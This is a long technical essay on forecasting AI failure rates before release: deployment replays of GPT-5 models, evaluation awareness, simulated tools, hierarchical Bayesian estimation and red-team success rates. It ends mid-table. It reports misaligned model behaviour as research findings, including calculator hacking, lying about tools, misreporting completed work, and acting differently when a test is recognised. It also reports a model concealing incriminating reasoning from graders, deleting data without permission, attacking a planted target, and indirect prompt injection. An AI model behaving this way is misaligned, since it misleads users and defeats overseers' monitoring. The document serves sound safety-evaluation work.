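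Over all 20 categories, the simulation was closer than the previous rate in 11. It did not do better on the average score that the researchers had named in advance. If a category has K failures in N replies, a forecast p receives the penalty

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

which is smaller the more probable the forecast made the observed count. To test the average difference in penalty, the researchers reasoned that if the two methods were equally good, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either one. There are about a million ways to assign signs to 20 differences, and 66 per cent of them favour the simulation at least as much as the real result did. That p-value of 0.66 gives no support to the claim that simulation beats the baseline.

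Common failures dominate this score. The same percentage error counts about 70 times as much for fabricated facts, which have a rate of 322 per 100,000, as for extremism, which has a rate of 4.6 per 100,000. Fabricated facts (statements the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise) counted most heavily against the simulation. Leaving out that category would have made the average favour the simulation, while leaving out lying about tools would have made the baseline's lead two and a half times as large. Because the result depends so much on single categories, it doesn't settle which method is better.

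The simulation looks much stronger among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It had a lower error than the previous rate in eight of them, the exceptions being calculator hacking, emotional reliance and mental health. Among the nine categories that changed less, it had the lower error in three. Some of this contrast is built in, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second. Also, nobody knows before release which group a category will fall into. But a developer who uses the previous rate as the forecast will never be warned of an increase, and a warning is the main thing a developer wants from a forecast.

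For a safety case, the developer would probably multiply the forecast by some margin and claim that the true rate is no higher than the result. With a margin of four, the simulated forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the previous rates would each have covered the real rate in 19 of 20 categories. Covering all 20 would have required a margin of 21 for the simulated forecasts, because of calculator hacking, but less than six for the previous rates. These figures come from one release examined with hindsight, so they don't establish what margin the next release will need.

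Conservative Bayesian inference relies heavily on the belief that a new version is no worse than the old one, and the same data can be used to test that belief. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the measured rate rose in 13 of the 20 categories, and in seven of those it rose by roughly half or more. A few of the smaller increases are probably noise, and changes in use may explain others. Even so, an assessor who had been 95 per cent confident in each category that the new version was no worse would have been badly overconfident.

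Simulation made better predictions than OpenAI's usual evaluations, which consist of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Those evaluations cover only nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three releases, the rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model scored zero on the prompts, so they could not predict a change in either direction.

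OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the rates range from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000, so any forecast that can tell common failures from rare ones will correlate well.

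### Which forecasts came before release

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts simply as preregistered, but the numbers in the table above are not the ones it had before release. The researchers filed their first forecasts on March 6, before the launch. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the measured outcomes until April 21. After that, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the baselines. Williams and colleagues report the comparison at each stage:

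| Forecasts | Closer than the previous rate | p-value | Closer than difficult prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

One error was a copying mistake in the registered baseline, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made the previous rate look like a much worse forecast in the category that most affected the score. The other correction strengthened the forecasts from difficult prompts. The researchers say the final result against those forecasts should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05.

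A developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the forecasts in the first row, and neither comparison was statistically significant on those forecasts. The April forecasts are a reasonable test of the improved method because the team hadn't seen the answers, but they don't show how the method performed when the release decision was made.

### Changed conversations or an unfaithful test

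A forecast can go wrong because the new model's users have different conversations, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product that they use. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate the two by replaying its own conversations through it:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate. Within each bracket the model is the same. Only the source of the prefixes differs in the first bracket, and only the test environment differs in the second. The two errors can partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

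The environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment therefore accounts for a factor of at least eight. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that served real users, which they say they have since fixed.

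Over the few months between these releases, conversations with the old ChatGPT model were a fairly good substitute for conversations with the new one, even though the prefixes contained the old model's replies as well as the users' messages. The serving software caused more error in the estimated rates than using old conversations did. Replaying the old model's conversations through the old model would reveal much of this error before release, because the developer already knows what the rates should be.

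It also suggests a correction. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.2, the harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, compared with 56.0 in real use. The simulation of GPT-5.4 gave 36.5. Scaling that up by the ratio between the two GPT-5.2 figures gives 54, much closer to the real figure of 63.4. The correction works only if the simulation distorts both models' rates by the same proportion. For this reason, OpenAI compares one simulation with another in its later *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a safety report that accompanied the model's release.

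### Weeks compared with versions

Failure rates also varied a good deal while the version stayed the same. In the typical category, they varied more between weeks of one deployment than between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, they varied more between adjacent deployments, so the biggest changes came with new versions.

Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment, so the weekly variation does not come only from what users asked. Some of it may also be due to chance. If GPT-5's 200,000 conversations were spread evenly over its 14 weeks, a failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would occur only once or twice a week, and its weekly rate would fluctuate even if nothing had changed.

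With those reservations, the finding counts against using a model's name as the boundary of a reference class. Records from two months of GPT-5.2 may differ more from each other than records from its last week differ from those of its successor's first week. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

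### Looking for failures nobody listed

The forecast covers only 20 categories, so the method includes an audit to look for others. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in these ChatGPT deployments. When they ran the audit retrospectively on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found the behaviour. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

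The researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 of GPT-5.4's replies, and an audit of real conversations after release found none. By the rule of three, 700,000 conversations without a failure would support a bound of 1 in 233,000. The researchers' threshold is less strict because they assume the audit needs ten examples to detect a pattern, and because they allow for up to ten new kinds at once. A behaviour at the threshold would occur 20 times in the sample on average, with a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring fewer than ten times. They also assume that the audit detects every behaviour with ten or more examples, which the one retrospective success can't establish.

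### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, much as a driver slows down near a speed camera. If so, tests and real use belong to different reference classes, and a clean test record says little about use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model to classify whole conversations as real or as tests, and by searching the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering:

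| | Real use | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests) |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Models recognized the conventional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations contain few such clues because real people wrote them. Models showed slightly less awareness of being tested in these replays than in real use. One explanation, from the comments on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is that models start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which may happen less often in a simple replay.

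Newer models may be more likely to recognise a replay as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of coding tasks in which Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the gap between it and the replay may reflect differences between models. A developer can't assume that later models will treat a replay as real use just because GPT-5.2 did.

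### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting others publish their chats. The researchers drew 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The forecasts missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They were right about which of two models was better in 64 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

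The loss of accuracy is surprisingly small for conversations this old, which suggests that many ordinary chat failures depend more on the model than on exactly who is talking to it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that WildChat conversations even triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although GPT-5.1 could not have learned the behavior from the models that first answered those users.

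Some errors were much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll tested five models and found that 95 per cent of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In six categories connected with work as an agent, such as misrepresenting completed work or lying about tools, the raw errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Ratios like these become huge when one rate is close to zero, so a few cases may account for much of that figure, but a score designed for rare events was also significantly worse. One possible explanation is that many of the conversations are short. About two-thirds have no more than two user messages, and in 3 per cent the user only says hello.

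An outside auditor also can't see the model's private reasoning. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour in the three GPT-5 models rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the larger comparison, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because a grader can hardly recognise hidden doubts without the reasoning that contains them.

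### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a chat requires only text, but a coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run programs or contact other computers. By the time of the test, those files and computers will have changed. Giving an unreleased model real access could also cause the harms the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees, originally carried out by GPT-5.4, and replayed the last step with GPT-5.5. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only connections to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated version of each final step and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6 per cent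 of the time when the simulator lacked these extra resources, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would produce.

Failure rates may differ between real and replayed sessions even if a judge can't tell them apart, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions through GPT-5.4. The rates of misaligned behaviour roughly matched the real ones. This result covers only tasks for which they could recover the full state of the code, and these may be simpler than the rest.

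OpenAI has since used the method on later models. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.5 would show slightly more misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.4 in coding work, nearly all of it minor. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. When OpenAI monitored employees' real use, it found increases of similar size. This is useful confirmation, but some of the replayed sessions came from a near-final version of Sol, which made the test easier than forecasting from the old model's sessions alone.

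For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks through both the new model and its predecessor, Sol. Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour and Astra received 34, a gap far too large to be chance. The gap may still overstate the improvement, because the graders rely on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. The graders could therefore have missed some of Astra's failures. A judge based on Sol also mistook the simulated session for the real one only 42.6 per cent of the time, so a stronger judge could detect some difference between them.

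The follow-up for ChatGPT was less satisfactory. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in advance, warning that the method was experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. When it replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Those figures measure how faithfully the simulation copies the product, not how well it predicts a new model's behaviour. To check a forecast, a developer has to keep the old graders and software running until the real data arrive, even after building better ones.

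### Failures that a replay would miss

The method gives little information about very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of a million. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest choosing prefixes that are more likely to cause failures and then correcting the estimate for that choice, which raises statistical problems of its own.

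The rates are also per reply. GPT-5.4 lied about tools in about 0.2 per cent of replies, so if replies failed independently, about 4 per cent of conversations with 20 replies would contain such a lie. If the failures cluster in a few conversations, the share is lower. The per-reply rate therefore can't be used directly in a safety case that defines a demand as a conversation unless it is known how much failures cluster. Replaying a single reply also leaves out what would have happened next, including how the user would have reacted and how the new model's own mistakes might have built up. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, though these were for ChatGPT and not for long tasks by agents.

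Grading errors are harder to notice, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the figure that later confirms it. If they miss half of all failures, an otherwise perfect forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be half the true rate. False alarms can make both rates too high. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false reports of fabricated facts, possibly more for one model than for another. The post-release check therefore tests whether the forecast predicts the rate measured after release, and a safety case still needs human review to show that the graders identify failures correctly.

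Finally, old conversations can't show what people will do with abilities that the old model lacked. This matters because a model's behaviour can differ greatly between settings. GPT-5.6 Sol received serious flags on 0.135 per cent of the replayed coding tasks. OpenAI also gave it extremely hard hacking problems, without the usual safeguards and with a tempting target planted outside the permitted area. It mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55 per cent of runs. OpenAI chose those problems to provoke misconduct, so the second figure doesn't predict behaviour in ordinary use, but replaying employees' everyday coding would not have revealed that the model could behave this way.

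## Hierarchical models that share evidence between groups

Replaying conversations gives a developer fresh evidence about a new model, but some groups of sessions, such as those in a rare language or with a newly added tool, will still be too small to judge by themselves. A hierarchical model, the usual tool for partial pooling, assumes that the groups' failure rates come from a shared distribution, so the estimate for a small group falls between its own observed rate and the average across groups. How far the estimate moves towards the average depends on how much the assessor expects groups to differ. When failures are rare, the records contain little information about how much they do.

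### The beta-binomial model

The standard hierarchical model for failure counts has two levels. At the lower level, a group has n sessions, k failures and an unknown failure rate q. If the sessions within the group are independent, the probability of its record is proportional to

q^k (1 − q)^(n − k)

At the upper level, the groups' rates come from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers describe it. The first, μ, is the average rate across groups. The second, ν, is the prior strength, which is higher the more alike the groups are. The density of the distribution is proportional to

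q^(μν − 1) (1 − q)^((1 − μ)ν − 1)

Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions. Both are powers of q and 1 − q, so the exponents add up and the result is another beta distribution, with mean

(k + μν) / (n + ν)

The prior therefore acts like ν extra sessions, of which μν failed. The same formula can be written as a weighted average of the group's own rate and the shared one:

[n / (n + ν)] × (k/n) + [ν / (n + ν)] × μ

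Statisticians call the pull towards the average shrinkage. If a group has ν sessions, its estimate moves halfway to μ, and if the group has nine times as many, its estimate moves a tenth of the way. The number of failures does not affect this fraction, so for a given ν, the formula shrinks the estimates of two groups with the same number of sessions by the same fraction, even if one had many more failures.

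When ν is zero, the groups share no evidence, and as ν grows the model approaches complete pooling. For rare failures, the standard deviation of the rates across groups is about √(μ/ν). Drawing all the groups' rates from one distribution assumes that the groups are exchangeable. The assessor can fix μ and ν in advance, estimate them from all the groups' records, or give them priors and average over their possible values.

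### One dangerous context among twenty

Suppose a developer tests a model in 20 contexts, with 1,000 sessions in each. One context has 4 failures and the others have none. The failing context's own rate is 4 in 1,000, and the average over all the contexts is 0.2 in 1,000. If the developer uses that average as μ, the estimates depend on ν as follows, in failures per 1,000 sessions:

| Prior strength ν | Failing context | Each clean context | Overall rate if the failing context becomes half of all use |
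|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no sharing) | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited (complete pooling) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With ν at 1,000, the estimate for the failing context is (4 + 0.2)/2,000, or 2.1 in 1,000. With ν at 5,000, it is (4 + 1)/6,000, or about 0.8 in 1,000, which is about a fifth of the observed rate. If the safety case allows 1 failure in 1,000 in any context, this context would fail with ν at 1,000 but pass with ν at 5,000.

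A developer who looks only at the overall rate would not notice the effect of shrinkage. While the contexts are equally common, the overall estimate is 0.2 in 1,000 in every row, because shrinkage raises the estimates for the clean contexts by the same total amount as it lowers the estimate for the failing one. The difference appears only when someone looks at the estimate for the failing context itself, or when that context's share of use grows.

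The counts are strong evidence against the lower rows. If every context had the same failure rate, the chance of all four failures occurring in a single context would be 1 in 8,000. Under the beta-binomial model with μ at 0.2 in 1,000, the counts are about 5 times as probable when ν is 100 as when it is 1,000, and 67 times as probable as when it is 5,000. A developer who estimated ν from the counts would get a value near 100 and report a rate of about 3.7 in 1,000. Sharing evidence hides the danger when the developer fixes a high ν beforehand or gives ν a prior that strongly favours similar groups.

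No single ν is cautious for every context. A low value gives a high estimate for the failing context but very low estimates for the clean ones, and raising it lowers the first estimate and raises the others.

### Predicting the next version

The groups can also be successive versions of a model. In the ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues graded, the rate of hateful output per 100,000 replies was about 11 for GPT-5, 38 for GPT-5.1, 18 for GPT-5.2 and 39 for GPT-5.4. A developer might want to predict the next version's rate from these four figures alone.

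Rates that differ by large factors are easier to model on a logarithmic scale, so assume that the logarithms of the versions' rates follow a normal distribution. The mean of the four logarithms corresponds to a rate of about 23 per 100,000. Their standard deviation, s, is 0.60, so a version typically differs from the centre by a factor of about 1.8. For M versions, the 95 per cent prediction range on the logarithmic scale is

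mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/M)

The 1 under the square root represents how far the next version may fall from the centre, and 1/M represents uncertainty about where the centre is. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and allows for uncertainty in s. It is 3.18 with four versions, but would be 1.96 if the developer knew the true spread. The range therefore runs from 23 divided by 8.5 to 23 multiplied by 8.5, or roughly 3 to 200 hateful replies per 100,000.

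If each of the 1.3 million conversations contributed one graded reply, there were about 400 hateful replies in all, and complete pooling gives a rate of 31 per 100,000, with a 95 per cent interval from 28 to 34. None of the four versions had a rate within that interval.

More conversations with each version would hardly narrow the prediction, because they would reduce sampling error but not the differences between versions. A very long record of an old version is worth few sessions of a new one for the same reason. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that the same holds for AI agents that attempt a set of tasks several times each, because extra attempts don't reduce the variation between tasks. For the four GPT-5 versions, sampling error accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variance in the logarithms, so even with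 unlimited conversations the range would still run from about 3 to 190.

If the spread stayed the same, 8 versions would narrow the range to about 5 to 106, and 20 versions would narrow it to about 6 to 85. Four versions are too few mainly because they give a poor estimate of the spread. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.34 to 2.2, so a typical version might differ from the centre by a factor of 1.4 or by a factor of 9. Four versions are also too few to reveal a trend, and the hierarchical model assumes there is none by treating their order as irrelevant. The range also covers only versions that resemble these four, and a version trained in a new way might not.

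From the first three versions alone, the hierarchical model would have given a range of about 1 to 400 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate of 39 falls inside that range, but so would almost any other rate. The replay forecast of 25 is much more useful because it came from running GPT-5.4 itself. The hierarchical range is mainly useful for checking claims that the next version's rate can be known from the earlier ones.

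*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar prediction from a trial in which 153 novices were set five laboratory tasks. They were randomly given either internet access alone or internet access and language models. A hierarchical model with partial pooling across tasks predicted that people with language models would succeed 1.42 times as often as the others on a similar task nobody had tried, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is only slightly wider than the one for the three core tasks, 0.69 to 2.35. Five tasks are too few to establish that tasks vary so little, so the narrow interval probably depends a good deal on the model's assumptions.

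### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published software for fitting hierarchical models to test results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tries it on AI models that are now outdated. The method usually draws the groups' log-odds, the logarithm of q/(1 − q), from a normal distribution instead of drawing their rates from a beta distribution.

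In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47 per cent on coding and 84 per cent on reasoning. Pooling all the answers would give about 78 per cent, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domain estimates. This estimate removes the effect of unequal test sizes, but it describes real use only if users ask for coding and reasoning about equally often.

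The institute also ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants with tools, usually with 10 attempts at each task. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A beta-binomial model, which lets each task have its own success rate, was expected to predict new results better than a binomial model without that variation. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found the same on a mathematics competition and on a benchmark of tool use. Because results cluster in this way, repeated runs of one prompt provide less evidence than runs of different prompts.

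Hierarchical models can also give steadier estimates when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results to see how much an estimate varies. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. This stability is useful, but estimates will also be stable when the prior outweighs the data.

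In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues suggest calling two models equivalent if the narrower of their 95 per cent intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule would be dangerous for rare failures, because having less evidence about one model widens its interval and makes the two more likely to count as equivalent. Suppose one model has run 60,000 sessions without a failure and another has run 300. By the rule of three, the first model's failure rate could be anything from 0 to 1 in 20,000, and the second's anything from 0 to 1 in 100. The first range lies inside the second, so the models would count as equivalent, although the second could fail 200 times as often.

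### Operational weights and imprecise priors

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose HIP-LLM, which builds on HiBayES but uses the beta-binomial model. It also adds operational weights, which combine the estimated rates according to each kind of task's share of real use, as in the reweighting sum. Kinds of task within one domain, such as two sorts of coding problem, share a μ and a ν, while separate domains share no parameters.

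The second feature is imprecise priors, which let the assessor state a range of priors instead of choosing one. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor thinks that a model succeeds on 80 to 90 per cent of reasoning tasks, with a confidence equivalent to seeing 30 to 100 results. HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for many priors that fit this description and reports the lowest and highest values it obtains.

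For the 20 contexts above, a developer unsure whether ν was 100 or 5,000 would report 0.8 to 3.7 failures per 1,000 in the failing context and 0.02 to 0.17 in each clean one. Readers can then see that whether the failing context meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 depends on how similar the developer judges the contexts to be.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a known true success rate of 58.6 per cent. With 1,900 results and the correct operational weights, HiBayES was off by 1.1 percentage points. Separate estimates for each kind of task, with uniform priors and no sharing, were off by 0.8 points. HIP-LLM gave a range of estimates, with errors from 0.4 to 1.2 points. Sharing did not improve accuracy here, but one simulation is weak evidence about the methods in general, especially about how they handle rare failures, because the simulated system failed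 41 per cent of the time. A larger simulation is harder to interpret because some of HIP-LLM's reported medians lie outside their own 90 per cent intervals, which is impossible.

### Grouping similar prompts

HiBayES and HIP-LLM need someone to define the groups. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) try to find them automatically in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. Their method converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts prompts with similar embeddings in the same cluster. It treats the number of clusters as unknown and gives more weight to cluster counts that fit the test results. All the prompts in a cluster share one rate, and the overall estimate weights every cluster equally, so a cluster of 40 paraphrases of one attack counts no more than a cluster with a single unusual prompt.

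Llewellyn and colleagues ran two small models 25 times on each prompt in four sets of attacks. Clustering reduced the average error in predicting held-out results by 4 to 73 per cent. Treating all the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

Clustering also changed the comparison between the two models. On one set of attacks, their simple averages were 31 and 21 per cent. Clustering with one kind of embedding moved them to 26 and 24. Hand-labelled clusters gave 20 and 23, reversing the order. Most of the apparent gap came from how many variants of each attack the benchmark happened to contain.

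The method pools all evidence within a cluster but shares none between clusters, because each cluster has its own uniform prior. This works badly when no run has failed. Under a uniform prior, a cluster with no failures is unlikely, and several such clusters are even less likely, so the method favours having few clusters. If 90 prompts each passed 100 runs, the published formula would put nearly all the weight on three clusters or fewer, whatever the prompts were about. A tester who has seen no failures should therefore choose the clusters from knowledge of the prompts, not from the results.

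### When most counts are zero

A clean record is just as uninformative about ν in the beta-binomial model. Suppose that all 20 contexts in the earlier example are clean, with 1,000 sessions each, and that the average failure rate across contexts is really 1 in 20,000:

| Prior strength ν | Chance that all 20 contexts are clean | Chance that a new context fails more than once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
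| 100 | 79% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 40% | 0.05% |
| Unlimited | 37% | 0% |

The clean record is only about twice as probable in the top row as in the bottom one, so it barely helps the assessor distinguish contexts that differ enormously from contexts that are all the same. Yet the chance that the next context is dangerous is around 1 per cent in the first two rows and zero in the last. The assessor's estimate of that chance therefore depends almost entirely on their prior for ν.

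The problem remains even with a few failures. In HiBayES's comparison of coding and reasoning, the standard deviation of the domains' log-odds has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, so the odds of success in a typical domain should be within roughly 10 per cent of the centre. Four failures can't override that expectation, though HiBayES's thousands of right and wrong answers easily did, giving estimates of 47 and 84 per cent.

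The following estimates apply different priors to the original example, in which one context has 4 failures in 1,000 sessions and the other 19 have none. They hold the average rate at 0.2 in 1,000 and let the log of each context's rate follow a normal distribution:

| Prior for the standard deviation between contexts | Estimate for the failing context, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.21 |
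| Half-normal, scale 1 | about 2.5 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | about 2.8 |

The first prior lowers the estimate almost to the average, even though the counts are strong evidence that the contexts differ. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe HiBayES's priors as non-informative, but for rare failures this prior carries more information than the data. HiBayES's prior for the overall average also suits benchmarks better than safety failures, because it puts 95 per cent of its probability on rates between 12 and 88 per cent. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before using it, which would reveal both problems.

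The exponential prior in the last row comes from another of the institute's tools, a method that ends a test once the estimates are precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method and warns that coarse groupings may hide differences in performance. By default, a test can stop when the interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. If the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, the interval must be less than 1 percentage point wide, so that the test does not miss a rare ability. An interval of 1 percentage point is still about 100 times too wide for a claim of 1 failure in 10,000.

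As with the discount on old sessions, a developer can use milder failures to estimate how much failure rates vary between contexts, and argue that the rates of severe failures vary at least as much. Without such an argument, the safety case should give the estimate under several priors, including one that allows rates to differ between contexts by a factor of ten or more.

### Letting an unusual group stand alone

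Statisticians who design clinical trials have a partial remedy for excessive shrinkage. Some trials test one drug on patients who have different cancers with the same mutation. Sharing results between the cancers reduces the number of patients needed, but the drug may work for most of the cancers and fail completely for one. A robust prior allows for this by drawing each group's rate from the shared distribution with probability 1 − w, and from a separate, much vaguer distribution with probability w. After the trial, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that a group's rate came from the separate distribution if its results fit the shared one badly.

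Suppose the developer with 20 contexts had chosen the overconfident ν of 5,000, but had also given each context a 10 per cent chance of standing alone. The failure rate of a context that stands alone follows a vague beta distribution with an average of 1 in 100 and a strength of only 100 sessions. Four failures in 1,000 sessions are about 97 times as probable under the vague distribution as under the shared one, so the probability that the failing context stands alone rises from 10 to about 91 per cent. Allowing for this possibility raises that context's estimated failure rate from 0.8 to 4.2 in 1,000, but raises the estimate for each clean context only from 0.17 to 0.18 in 1,000.

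The vague distribution must be chosen carefully. A uniform prior spreads its probability over rates up to 100 per cent, so it gives little probability to 4 failures in 1,000, even though it looks like the most cautious choice. The probability that the failing context stands alone would then rise only to about 15 per cent, and its estimated failure rate would be 1.4 in 1,000.

A robust prior also gives little protection before anything has gone wrong. A new context with 300 clean sessions looks just like the others, and in this example its probability of standing alone would fall from 10 to about 3 per cent. If the developer has reason to think the context is different, such as its access to new tools, w should start much higher.

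### Variation between nuclear plants

Nuclear risk analysts have long estimated failure rates for equipment, such as emergency diesel generators, that each plant uses too rarely for its own record to give a reliable estimate. They collect records from many plants and fit a distribution to the plants' failure rates, which describes what they call plant-to-plant variability. They use that distribution as the prior for an individual plant and update it with the plant's own record. A new plant has no record, so its estimate is the whole distribution, just as the estimate for the next GPT model was a range of 3 to 200.

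The method separates the variation between plants from the uncertainty about the average plant. More records make the estimate of the average more precise but do not reduce the variation between plants. An analyst who used the narrow distribution for the average as the prior for one plant would give that plant's own record too little weight.

The GPT-5 figures show how serious this mistake can be. Suppose a new version produces hateful output in 100 of every 100,000 replies, and the developer has graded 200,000 of them. If the developer uses the combined record of the earlier versions as the prior, that record counts as 1.3 million extra replies and lowers the estimate for the new version to about 40 per 100,000. A beta distribution with the same average and spread as the four versions' rates counts as only about 13,000 extra replies and gives an estimate of 95 per 100,000.

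Analysts can allow for variation between plants even when the records show none. A common default in American nuclear risk studies keeps the average rate but uses a wide distribution, whose 95th percentile is almost four times the average. If the average failure rate across contexts were 1 in 20,000, this would give a cautious estimate of about 1 in 5,200 for an untested context.

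## Using red-team samples to estimate rare failures

The methods so far work best when the tests resemble real use, but such tests produce few or no rare failures. Developers therefore also use red-team samples, which are sets of test inputs chosen because they are likely to cause failures. A red-team sample may produce thousands of failures of a kind that ordinary testing would hardly ever produce. To estimate a failure rate for real use from these failures, a developer also needs to know how often users send such inputs, and the sample doesn't contain that information.

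### What the attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of a red team's attacks that succeed. It differs from the failure rate in real use mainly because the testers choose inputs that are likely to make the model fail. Suppose a model fails 1 time in 10 on one kind of request, and the testers try only that kind. The attack success rate will be about 10 per cent whether that kind makes up half of real use or a millionth of it. Failure rates measured on the difficult prompts that Williams and colleagues compared with replayed conversations have the same weakness.

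Red-team attempts are also not independent draws from a fixed distribution, because a red-teamer who gets a promising answer adjusts the prompt and tries again. Someone who first succeeds on the fiftieth try and stops has a success rate of 2 per cent. If the same person then submits 50 variants of the successful prompt and all of them work, the rate rises to 51 per cent, although the model is the same and the red-teamer has found only one weakness.

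The rate also depends on what the testers count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave by hiding instructions in material the agents would read. The same record gives very different figures:

| Unit | Successful attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 8,648 in 271,588 | 3.2% |
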